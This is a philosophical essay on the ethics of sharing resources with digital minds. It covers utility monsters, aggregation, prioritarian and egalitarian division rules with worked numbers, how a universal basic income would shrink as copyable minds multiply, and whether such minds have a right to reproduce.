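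Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, casts doubt on several of these routes. A mind that never tired of one pleasure might repeat it forever and be unable to function, and it might do badly on an objective list theory that values a balance of goods. Mathers suspects that the most intense possible pleasure may be equally intense in every conscious mind, which would rule out a superhuman hedonic range. Mathers also notes that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive than humans. Running a mind faster would give it more subjective time, but a thousand subjective years might be much less than a thousand times as good as one. Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, infers that a hundred more years are not twice as valuable to one person as fifty, because it would seem irrational to give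 up a guaranteed fifty more good years for a 50% chance of a hundred and a 50% chance of instant death.

The respondents in Caviola and Saad's survey were also sceptical. They were asked how much super-beneficiaries would contribute to total welfare in the first ten years after a digital mind is created. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was 0%. They doubted that anyone could build such minds so soon or would profit from doing so. But the survey defined super-beneficiaries as individuals whose capacity for welfare vastly exceeds a human's. A digital mind with an ordinary capacity for happiness that cost a thousandth as much to keep alive as a human would be a super-beneficiary on Shulman and Bostrom's definition but not the survey's. Companies would have an obvious reason to make minds cheap to run.

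Any one of these routes is enough for the utilitarian argument. As long as the digital mind would gain more than Anna from each unit of resources she still has, transferring that unit increases total welfare. On this argument, the transfers should continue until she has nothing, unless she is useful to the digital mind or it starts to gain less from each extra unit than she would.

### Whether many small claims outweigh one large one

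Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh us, through greater numbers and through greater efficiency. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual that is unusually good at turning resources into its own welfare, but the first route they list is fast reproduction. Reproduction gives digital minds a larger total welfare, but it doesn't make any one of them, or all of them together, get more welfare from a kilowatt-hour than we do.

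The list has a partial defence. Most people gain less from their second million dollars than from their first. A digital mind could spend its second million on making another mind, which might gain as much as the original did from the first. A population that copies easily can therefore keep turning resources into welfare without diminishing returns. But this is a fact about the population, and it doesn't give any individual a stronger claim against Anna.

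*Artificially sentient beings* (Akova, 2023) applies Michael Otsuka's principle of nonaggregation to digital minds. Under this principle, our duties to help others depend on the strength of each individual's claim, never on the sum of claims. Suppose Anna needs electricity to survive a cold night, and the same electricity would give each of a billion digital minds one more minute of pleasant music. A utilitarian may have to give the electricity to the digital minds. Under Otsuka's principle, Anna should get it, because no single digital mind has a claim nearly as strong as hers.

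The principle protects Anna much less when individual digital minds have serious claims. If some energy could give Anna another day or a digital mind another year, the digital mind plausibly has the stronger claim even one-to-one. If both would die without the energy, their claims may be about equal, and philosophers disagree about what to do when there are more people on one side. John Taurek would toss a coin, which would give Anna an even chance however many digital minds also needed the energy. Others prefer a lottery weighted by numbers, in which she would have one chance in a thousand against 999 digital minds.

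Akova also considers refusing to add together the claims of sufficiently different kinds of being. A human might need food, water and security for a minimally decent life, while a digital mind might need knowledge and access to certain code, so combining their claims may make no sense. This argument is unconvincing for Anna's emulation, who is psychologically like Anna. It also gives humans no advantage, since claims we can't compare give us no reason to favour either side.

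Someone who does add up claims has to accept that a group can be a utility monster when none of its members is. Ponthiere shows this for people with unequal lifespans. He assumes that each year of life benefits from resources in the same way and with diminishing returns, and that N people live an ordinary span while O people live K times as long. The long-lived group counts as a collective monster if a utilitarian division would leave each ordinary person no more than a chosen fraction S of an equal share. This happens when

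K > 1/S + (1/S − 1) × N/O

The formula applies to digital minds that live more subjective years than humans. Let S be a tenth. With equal numbers of humans and digital minds, the digital minds would each need to live at least 19 times as many subjective years as a human to be a collective monster. With nine digital minds for each human, 11 times as many would be enough. A single digital mind among eight billion humans would need about 72 billion times as many. A larger population of digital minds can therefore be a collective monster even if each one differs much less from a human, and this is the version of the problem that Parfit thought we could imagine.

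### What deontological views protect

Deontologists have several reasons to deny that Anna must give her savings to a digital mind just because it would gain more from them. These reasons are often mentioned together, but they protect different things.

If such generosity is supererogatory, Anna does nothing wrong by staying in her home, though she may be admirable if she gives it up to keep a thousand digital minds running. Mathers warns against assuming that every deontological theory agrees. Contractualism, the view that morality consists of principles people could justify to one another, usually counts as deontological, and at least one philosopher has argued that it requires as much sacrifice as utilitarianism. Mathers guesses that it wouldn't require us to give everything to super-beneficiaries, because they would be unlikely to die or suffer badly without our help. But some digital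 minds could well be deleted if nobody paid for their hardware.

Nozick explains why it is also wrong to take other people's possessions. In his theory, rights are side constraints, which limit what we may do and are not goals to be traded off against others. Essential Scholars (2022), an introduction to his work, says he bases these constraints on the "fact of our separate existences". A digital mind that could get a thousand times as much welfare from Anna's savings therefore has no more right to take them than a thief does. This protects Anna from theft but leaves open what she ought to do with her savings.

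In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler argues that each person may give their own interests extra weight. This protects Anna only up to a point, because the extra weight is a multiplier. If she may count her own interests a hundred times as much as anyone else's, she may keep a resource unless someone else would gain more than a hundred times as much from it. A digital mind that would gain a thousand times as much could still have a claim on everything she owns. A multiplier above a thousand would protect her, but it would also let her avoid a broken arm even if a thousand strangers broke theirs as a result.

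Rawls objected that utilitarians treat society as if it were one person. It makes sense for Anna to put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because she gets the benefit herself. If humans starve so that a digital mind can be ecstatic, nobody compensates the humans. Rawls also thought justice should distribute primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which people need whatever their aims. On this view, a digital mind's extraordinary capacity for pleasure gives it no claim to a larger income. But that capacity doesn't reduce its claim either, and a Rawlsian could hardly give humans more merely because they owned everything first.

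These arguments work best for humans who already own something. Nobody owns the sunlight in space or the minerals on asteroids, so giving them to digital minds would not be theft. To set aside worries about rights and excessive sacrifice, Chappell imagines a pile of unowned resources and a "negative utility monster" that can't die and suffers terribly at every moment. Each unit of the resources could spare a human a week of mild suffering or spare the monster a year of agony. It seems right to give the whole pile to the monster, even though one individual's interests then outweigh everyone else's. Chappell thinks it is less obvious, but still defensible, that we should sacrifice what we already have to relieve the monster's suffering.

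*Super-beneficiaries*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, suggests that deontological views are "usually insensitive to scale" and that deontologists may not mind how anyone uses other galaxies. This would benefit digital minds that want those galaxies, but it doesn't help to divide the electricity and land that humans and digital minds both need on Earth.

The wrongness of theft also doesn't settle who should receive publicly funded aid. A strict objection to taxation rules out such aid whoever benefits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick thought that a legitimate state may only protect life, liberty, property and contract. Such a state couldn't pay a basic income to humans who had lost their jobs to digital minds. A less strict deontologist who allows taxation can support a basic income, but still has to decide who should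 receive it.

Nozick's theory protects owners only if they acquired their property justly, and it requires people to rectify past injustices in acquisition. If companies made their profits by forcing digital minds to work for nothing, even a strict believer in property rights might have to accept that much of the companies' wealth should go to those minds.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Even if property rights don't settle who should receive a resource, we could reject the utilitarian rule by caring about how well off each person already is. Chappell suggests this explains why Nozick's monster seems so much more objectionable than the negative one. Nozick's monster takes resources from people who need them and becomes even happier, whereas the negative monster is worse off than anyone else.

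Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines it as ranking outcomes by the sum

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where each w is one person's lifetime welfare and g is a function that always rises but gets less steep. Utilitarianism simply adds up the w's. Prioritarianism is a theory of which outcomes are better, so someone can combine it with deontological limits on how to bring them about.

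Suppose we have 100 units of resource to divide between Anna, who gets 1 unit of welfare from each, and a digital mind, which gets 1,000. To maximise total welfare, we should give Anna nothing. A prioritarian who uses the square root for g would instead maximise

√x + √(1,000 × (100 − x))

where x is Anna's share. The best division is the one at which moving a little more to either side would gain as much as it lost, and this happens when x = 100/1,001, or about 0.1. If g is the logarithm, the same method gives Anna exactly 50 units. If we minimise the sum of the reciprocals, 1/w, she gets about 97.

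More generally, suppose that the moral value of a little extra welfare for someone with welfare w is proportional to 1/w^γ, where a higher γ means more priority for the worse off. Anna's share is then 1,000^((γ − 1)/γ) times the digital mind's. The square root corresponds to γ = ½, the logarithm to γ = 1 and the reciprocal to γ = 2. As γ increases without limit, the division approaches the one that makes their welfare equal, in which Anna gets 99.9 units.

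These results differ enormously, although all the rules except the utilitarian one give some priority to the worse off. It is hard to see how anyone could know that the logarithm was right and the square root wrong without first deciding how much Anna should get. The logarithm has the attractive feature that she would get half however efficient the digital mind was, even if it were a million times as efficient as her.

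Equality of resources also gives each of them 50 units, but for a different reason. Dworkin imagined people with equal purchasing power bidding for everything in an auction, so that nobody ends up preferring anyone else's bundle to their own. Neither someone who is easy to please nor someone with expensive tastes gets more than anyone else. People with disabilities may get more, because Dworkin supplements the auction with insurance. On this view, the digital mind is fortunate that it can turn 50 units into 50,000 units of welfare, but that is no reason to give it more or less.

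Sufficientarians care most about whether everyone has enough. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, benefits below some threshold of welfare have absolute priority, and above it only the total matters. If the threshold is 20, Anna needs 20 units to reach it, and the digital mind needs only a fiftieth of a unit. The remaining 80 or so units should also go to the digital mind, because it gains more welfare from each one. Anna therefore gets only enough to reach the threshold, so her share depends on where it is set.

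### What happens when digital minds multiply

The example so far has included only one digital mind. The following table shows how many units Anna would receive if she shared the same 100 units with more digital minds of that kind.

| Rule | 1 digital mind | 9 | 999 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total welfare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise the sum of square roots | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
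| Maximise the sum of logarithms, or divide equally | 50 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Minimise the sum of reciprocals | 97 | 78 | 3 | 0.003 |
| Equalise welfare | 99.9 | 99.1 | 50 | 0.1 |

The logarithm protects Anna well against one extremely efficient digital mind but not against many. With 999 of them, she gets a thousandth of the total. Even under equal welfare, the rule most favourable to her, she gets a tenth of a unit when there are a million digital minds. This supports Mathers's distinction, since a view can stop one being from outweighing us and still let many do so together.

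Under a threshold rule, Anna keeps her 20 units as long as there are no more than 4,000 digital minds, because there is enough to bring everyone to the threshold. Beyond that number, someone has to fall short, and she has no special protection. If the threshold is high enough for a human to live on, it therefore protects humans from moderate growth in the digital population better than any of the prioritarian rules, but it doesn't protect them from unlimited growth.

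Some philosophers have looked for a form of prioritarianism that limits how much one person's welfare can matter. If g approaches a ceiling that it never reaches, enough ordinary people always outweigh a single monster. (The reciprocal rule has a ceiling of zero, which −1/w never reaches.) But the ceiling applies to each individual, so it doesn't limit how much a growing population can count for. Nojoumian (2024), in *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians*, asks whether prioritarians could add up claims in some cases but not others, because some of their theories add them up without limit and others hardly do so at all. Such a view might let Anna's survival outweigh any number of trivial pleasures, but it would presumably still let a thousand lives outweigh one.

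Prioritarians may have a reason to create more digital minds. *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* argues that they are implicitly committed to sometimes preferring a smaller total of welfare spread among more people. For example, if we add up the square roots of each mind's welfare, one mind with a welfare of 100 contributes 10 to the sum, while 100 minds with a welfare of 0.8 each together contribute about 89, although their total welfare is only 80. Someone who adopted prioritarianism to protect humans from digital minds would probably not want this result.

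Prioritarianism also doesn't require that any humans exist in the future. Suppose that the resources for one happy human life could instead support ten digital minds, each with a hundred times as much welfare. Total welfare, average welfare and the prioritarian sum are all higher if the ten exist instead of the human. The same comparison applies to every future human, so all three measures favor a future with no humans. We could avoid this conclusion by holding that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone in particular. But on a strict version of this view, we would also have no reason to conserve resources for future people if doing so changed who those people would be.

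### Giving priority to groups

Group prioritarianism avoids the effect of numbers by applying g to the total welfare of each group. Its supporters point out that many people would rather save polar bears from extinction than build a shopping centre on their habitat, even if building it would produce more total welfare. They think we should be fair to groups as well as individuals, and that humans and super-beneficiaries are separate groups because the difference between them explains the large gap in their welfare.

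With digital minds again a thousand times as efficient, humans as a whole should get about 0.1% of all resources if a group's total welfare grows with the square root of its resources, and half if it grows with the logarithm. Unlike the shares in the table, these don't fall as digital minds multiply, because a group's total welfare doesn't depend on how many members share its resources. With square roots and an efficiency ratio of ten thousand, humans should get 0.01%, which happens to be the share in a compromise that Shulman and Bostrom propose.

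This is the only one of these views that guarantees humans a share however many digital minds there are. But choosing the groups is a serious problem. If everyone is in a group of their own, the view is ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone is in the same group, it gives the same result as utilitarianism. Its supporters reply that our judgements about fair distribution should help us decide which groups matter. That seems a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it makes the theory useless for persuading someone who doesn't already think that humans deserve a separate share.

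The view can also make a group's share implausibly independent of its size. If we use logarithms and welfare stays proportional to resources, humans should get half of everything whether there are eight billion of them or one. A single surviving human would then be entitled to as much as a trillion digital minds put together, even if those minds were struggling to stay alive. It's also unclear which group's share Anna's emulation should draw on, since she thinks like a human but could live on as few resources as a digital mind.

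### Copies that face deletion

Prioritarians tend to favour humans in these examples because the humans are worse off. In reality, though, the worst-off might be digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a company could delete a digital mind as soon as a newer version was available and run the replacement on the same hardware. Many digital minds might then have adult psychologies and the potential to live for centuries, but exist for only a few hours. If it is especially bad or unfair to die young when one could have lived a long time, these minds would have a very strong claim to the resources that would keep them running.

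Suppose each good day adds one unit to a person's lifetime welfare. Anna has had 30,000 good days, and a digital mind has had one and is about to be deleted. If g is the logarithm, another day for the digital mind adds about 20,000 times as much to the prioritarian sum as another day for Anna. The rule that gave Anna half of the resources when she was competing with a blissful super-beneficiary would now put her almost last. This would be true even if the digital mind were not cheap to run.

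The result depends on whether the digital mind's life began when it was made by copying another mind. If it is a new person, it has had one day of life. If it is a continuation of the mind it was copied from, and that mind has lived happily for forty years, it may have had forty years and a day, and its claim to priority is much weaker. It might also care less about being deleted if other copies of it will carry on with the same friends and projects. But someone who wakes up as a copy of Anna and learns that she will be deleted that evening would presumably be as frightened as Anna would. It is not obvious that memories of another woman's forty years should count against her.

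## Equal welfare payments when the population can multiply

A government that pays everyone the same modest income would face this conflict if the number of people who qualify grew quickly, even if it weren't trying to maximise welfare. Shulman and Bostrom's example is a universal basic income, a tax-funded, unconditional payment to everyone, introduced to support humans who have lost their jobs to AI. They argue that if digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans, equal payments would fall as digital minds multiplied, first below what a human needs to survive and then towards what a digital mind needs.

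This assumes that many humans can't live on wages and that digital minds pay too little tax to cover their own stipends. Both assumptions depend largely on how copying affects wages.

### How copying could lower wages

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an emulated contract lawyer when someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without her job or possessions. She might agree if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living, even if it has to repay a loan for its hardware. Each new copy increases the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their wages, and she can keep agreeing until wages fall to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Wages would fall this far even if most emulations refused to be copied, because a few willing lawyers could fill the whole market. Hanson also expects repeated copying to favour minds that will work for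 very little and spend nothing on luxuries.

Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete. Suppose that hardware and electricity cost $10 a year, and that a million copies share a training cost of $1 million. Training then adds only $1 per copy, so the wage could be about $11, which is too little for a human who needs $1,000 a year for food and shelter.

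Human wages would not necessarily fall this low. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, concludes that full automation would greatly raise growth and reduce workers' share of output, but that wages could rise or fall. The economist Trammell explains what determines the direction. If doubling all workers and machines doubles output, adding robots that can do any human job is much like adding people, and wages need not fall. Wages reliably fall when robots are close substitutes for humans and doubling all workers and machines less than doubles output because something else, such as land, stays scarce. Wages can also fall without scarcity if investors move money from tools for human workers to production that needs no humans.

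Trammell thinks scarcity of natural resources is a weak force near present conditions, since only a small share of output pays for them. Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He argues that innovation has physical limits, so land and energy will eventually hold back production, and AI systems could bid up the price of land until humans can't afford food. His personal guess, which is not the output of a model, is a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. An economy with trillions of digital minds would be very far from present conditions, so Trammell's point is not very reassuring here.

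Low wages also don't have to make humans poor. In Hanson's growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages can fall below human subsistence while humans who keep a fixed share of all capital rapidly become richer. The basic income matters most to humans who own nothing.

### How fast an equal stipend shrinks

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the state has $100 trillion a year to distribute, there are eight billion humans, and a year's subsistence costs $1,000 for a human and $10 for a digital mind. The budget is nearly as large as today's world economy, so the example assumes that AI has made the world much richer. Nayebi (2025) calculates in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* that AI profits could pay for a basic income worth 11% of output, without new taxes, once AI is about five or six times as productive as existing automation.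 At that share, a $100 trillion budget would require total output of about $900 trillion.

With D digital minds, an equal stipend is

$100 trillion ÷ (8 billion + D)

The equal payment is $12,500 when there are no digital minds, and falls to $1,000 when the total population is 100 billion, of whom 92 billion are digital. A population of one million digital minds would have to double about 16.5 times to reach 92 billion. If it doubled every month, this would take less than a year and a half.

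The early doublings would cause little alarm, because after ten of them, with about a billion digital minds, the stipend would still be about $11,100. It would fall to $6,200 after 13 doublings, $1,360 after 16, and $720 after 17. A government that waited until the stipend had halved would have less than four months to act.

If there were 1.34 billion digital minds in 2050, Shiller's median estimate, the stipend would fall only to about $10,700. With about 91 billion, the top of Shiller's range, it would fall almost to human subsistence.

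These results don't depend on the $10 figure, so the equal stipend would still fail even if Mathers is right to doubt that digital minds will be cheap to keep alive. If a digital mind also needed $1,000 a year, the stipend would shrink just as quickly, and both groups would reach subsistence at the same time. The difference in living costs matters because digital minds could survive on a payment too small to keep humans alive. They could keep multiplying until there were about ten trillion of them and everyone received $10.

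### What a fair division would equalise

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that egalitarianism in general doesn't specify what should be equal, and cites the economist Amartya Sen's explanation of why the same resources don't give everyone the same options. Anna can survive for a year on $1,000, while her emulation could survive for a hundred years on the same amount, or perhaps pay for extra hardware and live through a hundred subjective years in one calendar year.

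The table compares several payment rules when there are 92 billion digital minds. It measures benefit in years of subsistence and assumes each extra dollar helps someone as much as the last. The "existing members" rule pays only those who were alive when there were one million digital minds.

| Rule | Each human | Each digital mind | Remaining inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | $1,000 | $1,000 | Humans get a hundredth of the benefit |
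| Equal benefit per recipient | $11,211 | $112 | Digital minds get a hundredth of the money |
| Most benefit per dollar | $0 | $1,087 | Humans get no money and no benefit |
| Subsistence for all, then equal money | $1,911 | $921 | Digital minds get less money, humans get less benefit |
| Humans only | $12,500 | $0 | Digital minds get no money and no benefit |
| Existing members only | $12,498 | $12,498 or $0 | Later arrivals get nothing |

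Shulman and Bostrom write that an unequal stipend "rationed on an equal-benefits basis" would send most of the money to digital minds with low living costs. This wording is confusing because it most naturally means that each recipient should benefit equally, which would give each human a hundred times as much money as each digital mind. Humans would then receive about 90% of the budget despite being 8% of the population. Their conclusion follows only if the state treats equal benefits as equally important whoever gets them, and so spends each dollar where it buys the most benefit. Their illustration, in which the state gives a digital mind a year of life rather than giving a human a day, fits this second reading.

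According to Equity Initiative's summary, Sen's 1979 lecture "Equality of What?" discusses utilitarian equality and total utility equality separately. The first gives each unit of welfare the same weight, whereas the second gives each person the same amount of welfare. The two principles lead to opposite policies when one group needs a hundred times as much money to get the same benefit.

What humans receive under the benefit-per-dollar rule also depends on how digital minds can use money. If money beyond the first $10 didn't help them, the state could keep all 92 billion alive for less than $1 trillion and have plenty left for humans. Humans get nothing only if digital minds keep benefiting from more money, for instance by running faster, or if there are enough of them to use up the budget at $10 each.

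None of the first four rules mentions what anyone runs on. The benefit-per-dollar rule would cut off an emulation whose obsolete hardware cost $1,000 a year just as it would cut off Anna. The humans-only rule would pay Anna and refuse this emulation, even though both need the same amount to survive. That is direct discrimination, and costs can't justify it. (States already pay more to citizens than to needier foreigners, but whether this can justify favouring a species is a separate question.)

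Limiting payments to existing members would treat the first million digital minds like humans, which looks more neutral, but a state that applied the rule consistently would also have to refuse payments to every human baby born later. If it made an exception for babies but not for new copies, only humans would receive payments once the original members had died.

### Whether humans are like people with costly needs

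Mathers doubts that non-discrimination requires the same payment for everyone. Many welfare states give disabled people benefits that other people can't claim, and few people consider this unfair to those who aren't disabled. If humans need more to survive than digital minds do, paying them more is probably permissible for the same reason. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar comparison when they defend a protected position for humans, mentioning other minorities that are expensive to support, including elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The royal family is an odd example, since most of the money spent on it doesn't go towards meeting needs.

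The comparison with disability is a good reason to pay humans enough to live on. Anna and her emulation have the same interest in being alive next year, and a state can satisfy it by giving Anna $1,000 a year and the emulation $10. But a state that relies on this argument must apply it to everyone. If another emulation needs $5,000 a year because nobody can move her off her old hardware, she should get five times as much as Anna. If the state refused, it would be favouring humans rather than responding to costly needs.

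The argument supports giving humans the first $1,000, but not $12,500 each while digital minds get nothing. It also doesn't show that the equal-benefit rule is right above subsistence. Someone can support a benefit that covers a particular extra cost, such as a wheelchair, without thinking that the state should make everyone equally well off.

A critic could reply that humans are not like disabled people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013), many philosophers treat disability as a paradigm of unchosen disadvantage. But humans, the critic could argue, need no more food than they ever did. Their needs are costly only compared with those of digital minds, which exist because someone chose to create them.

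This reply doesn't show that humans should get less. Suppose most people had an operation that let them live on a cup of sugar a week. Anyone who couldn't have the operation would become expensive to support by comparison, but they would still starve if the state gave everyone only a cup of sugar a week. Humans didn't choose to need food, and they need it just as urgently whether or not others can live without it.

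The reply is more convincing as an argument about who should pay. If a company creates a billion minds that can't support themselves, it seems fair to charge the company before cutting anyone's stipend. But the new minds didn't ask to exist, and what the company did doesn't weaken their claims. (Copies of someone who chose to copy herself may again be an exception.) If the company has gone bankrupt, the state still has to decide what to do for the minds it created.

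A more serious difficulty arises when there isn't enough for everyone. Subsistence for eight billion humans and D digital minds costs

$8 trillion + $10 × D

Paying according to need uses up the whole budget when there are 9.2 trillion digital minds. That is a hundred times as many as the equal stipend can support before humans fall below subsistence, but the population gets there in only about 6.6 more doublings. If it doubles every month, paying according to need delays the shortfall for humans by less than seven months. After that, the money that keeps one human alive could instead keep a hundred digital minds alive.

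Rationing in health care is a closer comparison than disability benefits, which rarely involve a choice like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Health Care Rationing* describes a debate in the 1990s over cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares treatments by how much they improve quality of life per dollar. Bioethicists disagreed about whether it is unfair for a patient's disability to affect rationing decisions. Anyone who thinks it wrong to give disabled patients lower priority because they gain less per dollar has a similar reason to object when the state abandons humans by following a benefit-per-dollar rule. However, it is hard to believe that a hospital should spend its last funds on one patient if the same money would save a hundred others. The costly-needs defence is therefore strong while the state can keep everyone alive, but much weaker once it can't.

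### When the stipend holds up

The problem would be far off if digital minds multiplied slowly. A population of one million growing at 1% a year would take about 1,150 years to reach 92 billion.

Nor would fast growth be a problem if each new mind brought in enough tax. Let t be the extra tax revenue from each digital mind. The equal stipend is then

($100 trillion + t × D) ÷ (8 billion + D)

As the number of digital minds (D) grows, the stipend approaches the tax revenue that each one brings in (t). If each brings in $2,000, the stipend is $2,840 when there are 92 billion of them, and it never falls below $2,000 however many there are. If each brings in $5, the stipend is about $1,005 when there are 92 billion, and it keeps falling as more are added. A mind that earns $11 a year can't pay $2,000 in tax, but the revenue could come instead from the profits of whoever owns the hardware, unless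 one thinks that property rights forbid such taxes.

Hanson suggests that politicians should tax emulations and copies and compensate those who lose from copying, since this would be better than a ban. But he admits in a footnote that, if we count each copy separately, the tax would move money from the poor to the relatively rich. It might also raise little money. A $1 tax on 92 billion minds that earn $11 each would raise only $11.50 per human.

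Economic growth could also keep the stipend from falling, but only if output grew faster than the population. In Hanson's growth model, computer prices halve every two years, and with machine intelligence, output doubles every 18 months. But his assumptions imply that the combined population of humans and machine intelligences doubles about every ten months, because creating more machine intelligences stays profitable for investors. If the government spent a fixed share of output on an equal stipend, the stipend would halve every two years. It would fall from $12,500 to $1,000 in a little over seven years, even as the economy grew to about 27 times its original size.

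Paying according to need would work much better in this model. If the cost of running a digital mind fell in line with computer prices, the total cost of keeping all digital minds alive would grow only as fast as output, and the cost of feeding humans would be a shrinking share of output. A state that could afford subsistence for everyone at the start could therefore keep affording it for as long as those trends lasted.

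However, this result relies on Hanson's assumption that investors create new minds to work, so each one adds to output. Someone who copied herself because she wanted a large family might create thousands of minds that had no work to do. They would add to the cost of the stipend without adding to the budget. If enough people did this, the budget could not cover even subsistence payments.

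## Reproductive liberty for minds that can copy themselves

A state could limit how many minds anyone may create, to protect its budget from people who create thousands of minds with no work to do. Most people would object to a similar limit on human births because they value reproductive liberty, the freedom to decide whether, when and how often to create offspring. Digital minds of equal status could make the same objection. The strength of that objection depends on why the freedom matters, since some reasons for it apply to copying much better than others.

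### What reproductive liberty protects

Quigley (2010), in *A Right to Reproduce*, distinguishes between a right against interference with reproduction and a positive right to reproduce or to get help reproducing. An emulation with only the right against interference could copy herself onto hardware she had bought, but nobody would have to buy hardware for her. The legal scholar John Robertson gave reproductive liberty what he called presumptive primacy. Rorty explains in *Robertson (1994): The Presumptive Primacy of Procreative Liberty* that this means anyone who wants to limit it has to justify doing so.

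According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012), a right against interference with procreation may rest on people's authority over their own bodies and their most important decisions, or on their strong interest in creating and raising a child. Many people also distrust any state that decides who will be born.

The right to bodily integrity strongly protects humans' reproductive liberty. To make sure that Anna has no more children, a government would have to force contraception, sterilisation or abortion on her. Her emulation needs a computer to run each copy, so a government could limit copying by controlling access to hardware, without interfering with the emulation's code. Bodily integrity therefore gives the emulation little protection against such limits. It does count against copying her without her consent, and against altering her code so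 that she can't make copies, which would be much like sterilising her.

Enforcement could still be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor privately owned computers, because people could secretly create and abuse digital minds on them. Inspecting the emulation's computer could mean searching her mind, whereas Anna would only have her property searched. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital inspector that forgets everything after reporting whether it found a crime. This would protect the emulation's secrets, although she might still resent the search.

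The interest in having a family gives some support to a right to copy oneself. Robertson (2000), in *Why Human Reproductive Cloning Should Not in All Cases Be Prohibited*, argues that if cloning became safe, couples who are infertile or carry a serious genetic disease should have a presumptive right to it. He leaves open whether fertile couples have this right, because they would be claiming a right to select their child's whole genome as well as a right to reproduce. An emulation resembles an infertile couple in that copying may be the only way she can have offspring related to her, but she also resembles a fertile couple in that copying determines her offspring's entire mind.

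Robertson adds that infertile couples want a child, not a duplicate of one partner. Copying produces a duplicate. In *New in Draft*, Eric Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person, Shriya, who copies herself while she and Alaleh have a newborn. The copy seems to be a second partner for Alaleh, not a second child, and might stay at home with the baby while the first Shriya goes to work. The interest in parenthood therefore supports commissioning and raising an immature digital mind more strongly than it supports copying an adult. But Schwitzgebel points out that creators could choose any starting point between infancy and maturity, so a law that treated the two differently would have to draw an arbitrary line.

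This interest also doesn't support a right to make unlimited copies. Sarah Conly argues in *One Child* (2016) that humans have no right to more than one child when population growth threatens serious harm, because one child is enough for a family. Even if one is too few, a thousandth copy adds very little to anyone's family life. Anca Gheaus argues that the interest in raising children itself limits the right to procreate, because each generation must leave enough for later generations to raise children too. An emulation who filled all the available hardware with her own copies would leave other digital minds no room for a family.

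Onora O'Neill proposes a stricter condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people exercise the right to procreate only if they intend to raise the child to have a life at least normal for its society. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an emulation who wants the largest possible clan. Her copies share this desire, so they all keep copying themselves until they can't pay for their electricity. O'Neill could say that the emulation has no right to make copies she doesn't intend to support. But if such clans made up most of society, life at bare subsistence would be normal, and O'Neill's condition would exclude very little.

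A company that makes ten thousand copies of a good accountant has no body to protect and no interest in parenthood. *Do Motives Matter?* suggests that it seems to matter morally whether someone creates a child to love or to support them in old age, and creating workers for profit is closer to the second. The company may have some commercial freedom, but states restrict that freedom for much weaker reasons than bankruptcy. If the accountant wants descendants, she can appeal to her own reproductive liberty, but that doesn't entitle her employer to make thousands of copies of her.

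The fear of state control over reproduction applies to digital minds at least as strongly as to humans. A government would know little about how a couple's children would turn out, whereas it would know a copy's character and opinions in advance and could let only its supporters copy themselves. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that without regulation, whatever reproduces fastest in the short run would override the values of existing electorates. A limit on the number of copies is therefore easier to defend than a power to choose which minds may copy themselves.

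### Babies from garden debris

Shulman and Bostrom ask us to imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. At one every five minutes, one person could have about 105,000 babies a year. If even a few people did this without being able to support their children, they would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would respond by requiring prospective parents to post a bond covering their children's needs, or by allocating permits under a quota. If we would accept these limits, they argue, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

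A prediction that societies would impose limits doesn't show that the limits would be just, since governments have restricted reproduction for terrible reasons. But there is a good reason for limits in this case, because the enthusiast's children would have urgent needs that others would have to meet, and she has no comparable interest in having the last hundred thousand of them.

Unlike these babies, who need years of care, a copy can start work the day it is made, so a thousand copies with good jobs might be no burden. But a copy can also start copying itself that day, and a clan that doubled daily would overtake the reactor owner's annual output in 17 days. The case for limits is therefore weaker than in the reactor example when new minds can support themselves, and stronger when they can't.

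The example also makes limits on copying look milder than they might be. Humans who lost access to the reactor could still have children in the usual way, but some digital minds might be able to reproduce only by copying themselves. A fairer comparison is with humans who could have children only by using the reactor. We would probably still accept a limit on how many children they could have, but not a ban on having any.

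The history of population policy is a stronger reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how twentieth-century eugenic movements imposed contraception, sterilisation and abortion on people. Controlling hardware avoids this violence, but those policies were also wrong in other ways. Some critics see a continuity between eugenics and later policies that offered poor women medical aid only if they accepted contraceptive implants. A state would be doing something similar if it paid an emulation her basic income only if she promised never to have offspring.

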